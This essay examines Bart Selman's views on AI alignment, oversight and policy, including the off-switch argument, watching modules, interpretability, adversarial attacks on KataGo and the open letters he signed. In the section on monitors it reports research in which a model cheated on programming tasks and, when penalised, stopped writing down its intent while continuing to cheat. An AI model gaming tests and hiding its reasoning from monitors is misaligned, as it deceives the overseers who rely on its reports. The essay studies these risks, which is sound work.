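In his essay for the project's final report, Russell rejected putting values into a machine. He wanted the machine to aim at satisfying human preferences while remaining uncertain what they are, and to learn about them from what people do. To see why the uncertainty matters, suppose a machine estimates that an action has a 70% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 30% chance of being worth −10 (the numbers are invented). If it simply acts, the expected value is +4. If it lets the owner stop it, and the owner does so only when the action is bad, the expected value rises to +7. So the machine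 has a reason to leave its off switch alone. If it were certain that the action was worth +10, the owner's judgement would add nothing and the machine would no longer have that reason. The result also depends on the owner judging correctly.

A machine that serves many people has to learn many sets of preferences and weigh them against each other. Russell acknowledged that if it gives more help to those who feel most strongly, everyone has a reason to exaggerate. Some people enjoy the suffering of others, and he asked whether a machine should ignore such preferences. He also noted that a machine might satisfy people by changing what they want, which he thought social media had already done.

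Selman's complaint is therefore unfair to Russell, though it may be fair to others. A narrower version of it holds, because any rule for weighing preferences is itself a moral position that some people reject. In the same report, the philosopher Shannon Vallor argued that people's preferences are not a reliable guide to what they ought to do, and that no fixed rule explains why people may refuse to be locked up for their own safety but may not refuse to wear a seat belt. A machine that learned only from people's behaviour would not learn the reasons behind it.

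This is a serious obstacle for a system that advises on taxes or chooses what people read, but a much smaller one for preventing extinction, which almost everyone opposes. Selman said that people can probably agree on certain basic moral values.

### Limits, watchers and explanations

Selman set out his main technical proposals in the January 2015 slides. He saw little hope of restricting the technology itself and thought it more promising to keep each system's behaviour within acceptable boundaries. One way was to prove mathematically that a system would stay within them. Another was to have a separate AI module "watch" the system as it ran.

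Such proofs are a form of verification, which the 2009 panel had also wanted researchers to study. Selman pointed out the main difficulty, which is that a proof needs a description of the system's surroundings, and these may be new or unpredictable. Engineers might prove that a car always brakes for a pedestrian its cameras have detected, but the proof would not cover a pedestrian the cameras had missed. By 2026 researchers could prove narrow facts about neural networks, such as that no tiny change to a particular image will alter how a network labels it, but nobody could prove that a large language model would behave acceptably in an open conversation.

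The Sokoban research offers a more modest check. A planner produces a list of actions, and the three researchers pointed out in their 2021 paper that people can inspect and simulate the list before any action is taken, even if the network that helped find it is hard to understand. This works well for a puzzle, where the rules are complete, but in other settings a simulation can miss whatever its designers did not foresee, which is the same problem that limits the proofs.

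A watching module helps here because it can respond to events that nobody predicted. This has become the most widely used of his proposals, and AI companies now run separate models that look for dangerous requests and misbehaviour. But the watched system may learn to evade them. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had one model read another's written reasoning and flag cheating on programming tasks. It caught a great deal of cheating, but when the researchers penalised the flagged reasoning during training, the monitored model often kept cheating and stopped writing down that it intended to.

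By 2021 Selman was putting more weight on interpretability, the study of what a network has learned and how it reaches its results. In an undated statement for the Future of Life Institute, he named safety and interpretability in deep reinforcement learning as his closest research interests. He did not want people to settle for a system's own explanations. Developers can ask a system to justify a decision without using the words "gender" or "race", he said, and it will come up with something that sounds good. He also regretted that outside researchers could not examine AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other games. The tools have improved a great deal since then, as the work on translation shows, but they remain partial. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

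### Trust without understanding

Gomes and Selman did not expect AI ever to be completely interpretable. In "The Need for Trustworthy AI", their essay in the report by Wallach and colleagues, they argued that some useful analyses are too complex for anyone to follow. Their example was the roughly 300 new hydropower dams proposed for the Amazon basin. Each combination of dams affects energy, fish, sediment and earthquake risk differently. Their method approximates, to within 5%, the set of combinations that cannot do better on one count without doing worse on another. People can then choose among these, which avoids the single objective that Selman blames for misalignment, but they have to trust a calculation they cannot check in their heads.

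The essay compares two chess programs to show that such trust can be more or less justified. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, examined every line of play to a certain depth. People cannot follow its calculations, but they understand its method and can see why it would miss nothing within that depth. AlphaZero is the stronger player, but it relies on a neural network's evaluation of each position. Gomes and Selman suspected that the network might be badly wrong about some unusual positions, as image recognition networks are about specially altered pictures, so they considered AlphaZero less trustworthy than Deep Blue.

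Researchers later found such a weakness in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for flaws in KataGo, an AlphaZero-style program that plays far better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games, mainly by surrounding a ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo wrongly rated as safe. A strong amateur learned the method and won with it unaided. KataGo lost even though it searches ahead, which Gomes and Selman had expected to reduce such errors. This is much better evidence than the story about corners that a system can outplay everyone and still miss something people find obvious. It is also the reason to doubt Selman's earlier hope that smarter machines would stop being misjudged.

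At the Carnegie Council in 2018, Selman hoped that developers would choose the more trustworthy design even if it performed slightly worse. Three years later he feared that AI would become so useful and profitable that alignment would slip into the background, which is a good reason to think developers will not make that choice unprompted. The essay proposed building trust in AI the way society builds it in doctors and engineers, with professional bodies that weigh risks and ethics, and with careful testing where proofs are out of reach. But testing is a weaker safeguard for machines than for people. Doctors tend to fail in familiar ways, so an examiner knows roughly what to look for, whereas the Go program KataGo had beaten strong players for years before anyone thought to test it with a ring of stones.

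## The letters he signed and the policies he supports

Selman signed at least six public texts on AI between 2015 and 2023. Four came from FLI: *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a letter on autonomous weapons, the Asilomar AI Principles and *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Present and past presidents of AAAI wrote another, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*.

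| Date | Text | What the signatories wanted | Selman's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | FLI letter on robust and beneficial AI | More research on making AI systems do what people want | Helped to write it; signed |
| July 2015 | FLI letter on autonomous weapons | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | Signed |
| 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | Adherence to 23 principles for AI research and development | Joined the discussions; signed |
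| March 2023 | FLI pause letter | A halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Signed |
| 2023 | Letter by AAAI presidents | Safety research, university access to companies' models, regulation of applications | Signed as a past president |
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety statement | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction from AI | Signed |

### From research to principles

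Of the letters he signed, Selman contributed most to the 2015 letter on robust and beneficial AI. He and his Cornell colleague Carla Gomes helped write it, according to *Cornell joins pleas for responsible AI research* (Ju, 2015). Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drafted the longer accompanying list of research topics, and thanked Selman and more than a dozen others for feedback.

AI researchers had mostly worked on making systems more capable, regardless of how people used them. The signatories asked only for more work on making AI safe and useful to society, in law and economics as well as computer science, and cited the 2008–09 AAAI panel as an early example. They made no claim about when advanced AI would arrive or how dangerous it would be, so people who disagreed about both could sign. Hibbard and Arel, who had criticised the panel for being too calm, signed, as did both of the panel's chairs.

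The Asilomar AI Principles came out of an FLI conference in 2017. Selman told Conn that he had discussed them with other participants over lunch, and that most had seemed obviously reasonable while a few needed changes. He signed because AI was no longer just an academic subject and now affected society directly, so researchers and companies needed guidelines. He thought researchers had to be involved because the person who writes a program is often the only one who knows what is in it. He had heard this from a speaker at another conference, who gave the example of car-control software full of safety risks that only its developer knew about.

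Selman agreed with the principle that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, though he pointed out that exciting progress in AI had stalled before. He also supported the principle that everyone should benefit from the wealth AI creates. He had told Ju in 2015 that technology was arguably already taking away more jobs than it created, but he left the remedy to politics. The principles also rarely commit anyone to a particular action, which makes them easy to sign. Another principle is that advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth, so people should plan for it with matching care and resources. Six years after the principles came out, the pause letter quoted this one as a standard that AI companies were failing to meet.

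### Whether to slow down

In March 2023, Selman signed an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories thought the companies were racing to build systems nobody could understand or reliably control. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose it if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, the companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside auditors to enforce. The Future of Life Institute listed Selman third among the prominent signatories, after the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

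The best argument for a pause is that any company stopping alone falls behind its rivals, so each may carry on even if all of them would rather slow down. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at Michigan who also signed, told Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, that he thought a pause was unlikely partly because the companies did not trust one another to stop. A halt that covers everyone, with outside checks, would remove that obstacle. According to Sharma (2025), Russell argued that governments move slowly and needed time for regulation to catch up.

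In his 2015 slides, Selman had raised the difficulty that dangerous and harmless uses of AI depend on the same technology. A limit on large training runs also partly avoids this problem. Only a few companies had the computing power to go beyond GPT-4, so a government could restrict them without restricting face recognition or driverless cars. This advantage shrinks over time because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing power.

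The best clue to why Selman signed the pause letter is probably a remark he made in 2021, when he feared that AI would work too well for anyone to push back and say "we have to take a step back". The letter used almost the same words, describing the pause as "merely a stepping back" from a dangerous race. Some of his other remarks had made him seem unlikely to sign. In 2017 he told Conn that AI was "not something we should stop", and he closed his 2021 interview with the Future of Life Institute by worrying that people overwhelmed by the risks might decide not to build useful systems. But both remarks were about AI as a whole, and the pause explicitly did not apply to most AI development.

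Selman seems never to have publicly explained why he signed, and his signature alone reveals little, because other people signed for varied reasons. Struckman and Kupiec, two students at MIT, emailed 143 people, mostly early signatories, and got 37 responses. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Many wanted to alert regulators or the public, and some hoped to give companies an excuse to be careful. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". The sample is small and may not be representative. Selman is not among the named participants, although some stayed anonymous. All the respondents thought that AI companies should not be moving at that speed without restraint, and this is the safest thing to infer about Selman too.

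Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 panel, called the pause "a terrible idea", Fortune (2023) reported. He saw new applications helping people in education, healthcare and food. He also thought that only governments could enforce a halt, and that it would be bad policy for them to stop technologies they did not understand. His argument about enforcement is stronger than his argument about applications, because companies could have kept building applications with GPT-4 and less powerful models during a pause. In an Associated Press story republished by GBH, James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, liked the idea of a pause but called the letter vague and said it did not take the regulatory problems seriously.

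The safety standard was also far too strict for the timetable. The letter required systems to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but Selman's own field of verification has no method that could show this for a large language model, and six months of work would not have produced one. Meeting the standard literally would have required a much longer halt. The companies did not pause, and they have since trained many systems more powerful than GPT-4.

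### The other two letters of 2023

The letter by AAAI presidents is much calmer. Its nineteen signatories wrote that AI was already helping with cancer screening and had revealed the structure of hundreds of thousands of proteins. They listed errors, bias, threats to privacy, criminal use and lost jobs among the risks. They wanted governments to fund research on large models and regulate applications "insightfully". They also wanted companies to open their models to university researchers and share what they knew about safety. They did not mention a pause, extinction or loss of control.

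The argument for this letter is that its requests were practical and would still be useful after any pause ended. Six months without new models would achieve little if the researchers best able to find the models' faults could not examine the existing ones. But the presidents did not say what should be done if safety research falls behind, and regulating applications may come too late if a system is dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it.

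The two letters are compatible. The pause letter also asked for regulation and public money for safety research, and the presidents' letter does not rule out a pause. They differ on how urgent the situation was, since the pause letter described a race out of control and the presidents' letter described a field whose researchers were "hard at work" on its problems. Selman is the only one of the nineteen presidents whom FLI lists among the pause letter's prominent signatories. Perhaps he thought the situation was urgent and saw the presidents' letter as a set of useful next steps, or perhaps he signed the pause letter as a warning and agreed more closely with his fellow presidents. His later statements fit the second reading slightly better, because he kept asking for research and access but apparently not for a pause.

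The Center for AI Safety's statement is a single sentence that puts the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Some people who had not signed the pause letter signed this one, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) reports that he had complained that the earlier letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Such a short statement can show how many experts take the danger seriously, but its signatories may agree on nothing else. Selman, Horvitz and McAllester all signed it. In 2009 the three had been on a panel that publicly said radical outcomes were unlikely.

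FLI went further in October 2025 with its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Russell, who signed, said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a proposal to require adequate safety measures, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. More than 134,000 people have signed, and it is unclear whether Selman has. His signature on the pause letter is weak evidence that he signed this one, because in 2021 he looked forward to superintelligence as a complement to human thought and thought the risk of it turning on people was manageable.

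### Inside the profession

Selman has also tried to change what AI researchers work on. In 2016 he co-founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Russell leads and which later helped fund the Sokoban research. In an undated statement for the Future of Life Institute, he argued that some research money should go towards guarding against existential risks because nobody can fully foresee how AI will develop.

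In 2021, as president of AAAI, Selman told the Future of Life Institute that the association had begun asking researchers whose work touches on safety or alignment to write impact statements about its possible effects on society. He wanted research proposals to discuss these effects too. Writing such a statement takes little effort and gets researchers to think about the effects, but they are judging their own work and have an obvious reason to play down its dangers.

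Perry asked whether existential risk belonged at AAAI. Selman thought there was room for it among roughly 10,000 submissions, but he had not seen a paper on the subject. He said he would encourage serious ones, including position papers, which argue for a view without reporting new results. He saw more progress in computer science departments. Job candidates at Cornell had started to talk about alignment, so the department had to learn what it meant, and most departments now accepted that they should teach students about ethics.

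### Autonomous weapons

The clearest case of Selman supporting a ban is autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Ecohustler's *Slaughterbots* lists him among the people who signed FLI's letter against them. The letter, which FLI now publishes as *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016), warned that these weapons would become cheap and common because they need no rare materials, and that terrorists and dictators would then get them too.

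In 2017 Selman told Conn that whether countries could avoid an arms race was a much harder question than whether they should. By 2021 he was more hopeful. He told the Future of Life Institute that he was "definitely" in favour of treaties, since no country would want small groups to have such weapons, and countries had so far managed nuclear weapons reasonably well. He also thought the diplomatic channels would take time to build and that countries could later use them to discuss other AI risks.

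The letter he signed contains the best objection to his comparison. Nuclear weapons require costly materials that inspectors can look for, whereas an armed quadcopter can use parts and software sold everywhere. A treaty could still restrain armies, which buy weapons in large numbers and train with them openly, but it would do less to stop the small groups that worried Selman. Major military powers have since made autonomous weapons central to their plans, so a full ban is harder to achieve than it was in 2015.

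He liked the principle that a human should always make the decision to kill, but he noted that a defensive system may have only a fraction of a second to react to an incoming aircraft. That is too little time for a person to decide, and the reaction may kill the pilot. He expected that experts would have to judge each system's safeguards separately. His view fits the letter, whose proposed ban covers only offensive weapons, but it also leaves a large loophole, because any government can describe a fast weapon as defensive.

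### When companies profit from harm

Selman's view of regulation for civilian AI depends on whether a company loses or makes money when its product does harm. Nobody will ride in driverless cars unless they are safe, so he expected their makers largely to regulate themselves. Social media companies profit from the false news that their systems spread, and he thought governments might have to forbid some practices. A rule that applies to every company also keeps the responsible ones from being at a disadvantage. He admitted that he had no good solution for finance, where trading firms keep their systems secret to stay ahead and so may be creating risks that no outsider knows about.

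He did not apply this reasoning to the companies trying to build AGI, but it clearly applies to them. They have good commercial reasons to prevent everyday failures that annoy customers, but much weaker reasons to spend money on preventing a rare catastrophe, because most of the harm would fall on other people. By Selman's own test, regulation is most needed to prevent such catastrophes.

European policymakers had discussed giving people a right to an explanation when an AI system makes a decision about them. Selman thought this sounded like progress, but that the policymakers had overlooked how easily developers can get a system to make up an explanation. This was partly why he wanted better public education about AI.

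### Sharing with China

Selman regretted the growing separation between AI research in the United States and China. Competition had brought more money for research, including safety research, but he thought alignment would be harder to manage if each country hid its advances. More researchers looking at a system from different angles would find more of its faults. He also denied that AI was a zero-sum game, because better diagnosis or remote healthcare would help patients in both countries, wherever it was developed.

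One of Perry's two objections in the 2021 interview was that sharing the most advanced systems would bring AGI sooner and put it in the hands of people who might misuse it. Selman accepted this but thought openness was safer overall, because it helps researchers agree on common standards. His argument is much stronger for sharing test results and methods for finding faults than for sharing the systems themselves. American and Chinese researchers could exchange those results and methods without giving each other their best models.

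Perry's other objection was that a country might still gain more by racing, even if everyone benefits from AI. Selman replied that scientists compete and share at the same time, because those who keep their results to themselves miss out on what their colleagues find. Perry then asked why anyone would share a "final invention", a machine that could make every later discovery faster than any rival. Selman answered that science has no endpoint, and that a country with the best AI would still face other countries' nuclear weapons. Neither reply meets the objection. A country that owned such a machine would no longer need other scientists' discoveries, so it would lose that reason to share its own. The threat of nuclear war may be a reason not to seek dominance, but relying on that threat is not reassuring.

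### Public computing

Selman has pushed most consistently for public support of AI research outside the big companies. In 2019 he and Yolanda Gil, then AAAI's president, led work on a 20-year roadmap for AI research in the United States, with input from more than 100 researchers. It proposed a national infrastructure of shared data and computing power that almost any organisation could use. Selman told the Future of Life Institute that the aim was to keep AI research from being concentrated in a few large private companies. The proposal is also the closest he has come to a remedy for the inequality he considers the biggest short-term risk, although access to computing power would do little for people who had lost their jobs.

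He returned to the idea in May 2024 in *The State of AI*, his slides for the National Science Board, which oversees the US National Science Foundation. He argued that larger networks trained on more good data perform better, that companies owned the best ones, and that universities needed shared resources of the same quality to advance science and develop reliable, fair and safe AI. He suggested national models with names such as "ScienceGPT", possibly built through partnerships between government and business.

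These slides seem to be his latest detailed public statement on policy. He was on the AAAI panel that reported in March 2025, but its report is the work of a group. The slides are in some tension with the pause letter he had signed fourteen months earlier. A national model able to compete with the companies' best might well have been more powerful than GPT-4, and training it would have added another entrant to the race. Selman could reply that university researchers would be able to examine a public model, which they could not do with AlphaZero. The AAAI presidents had already called for companies to let university researchers study their existing models, which would provide much of that benefit at lower cost.
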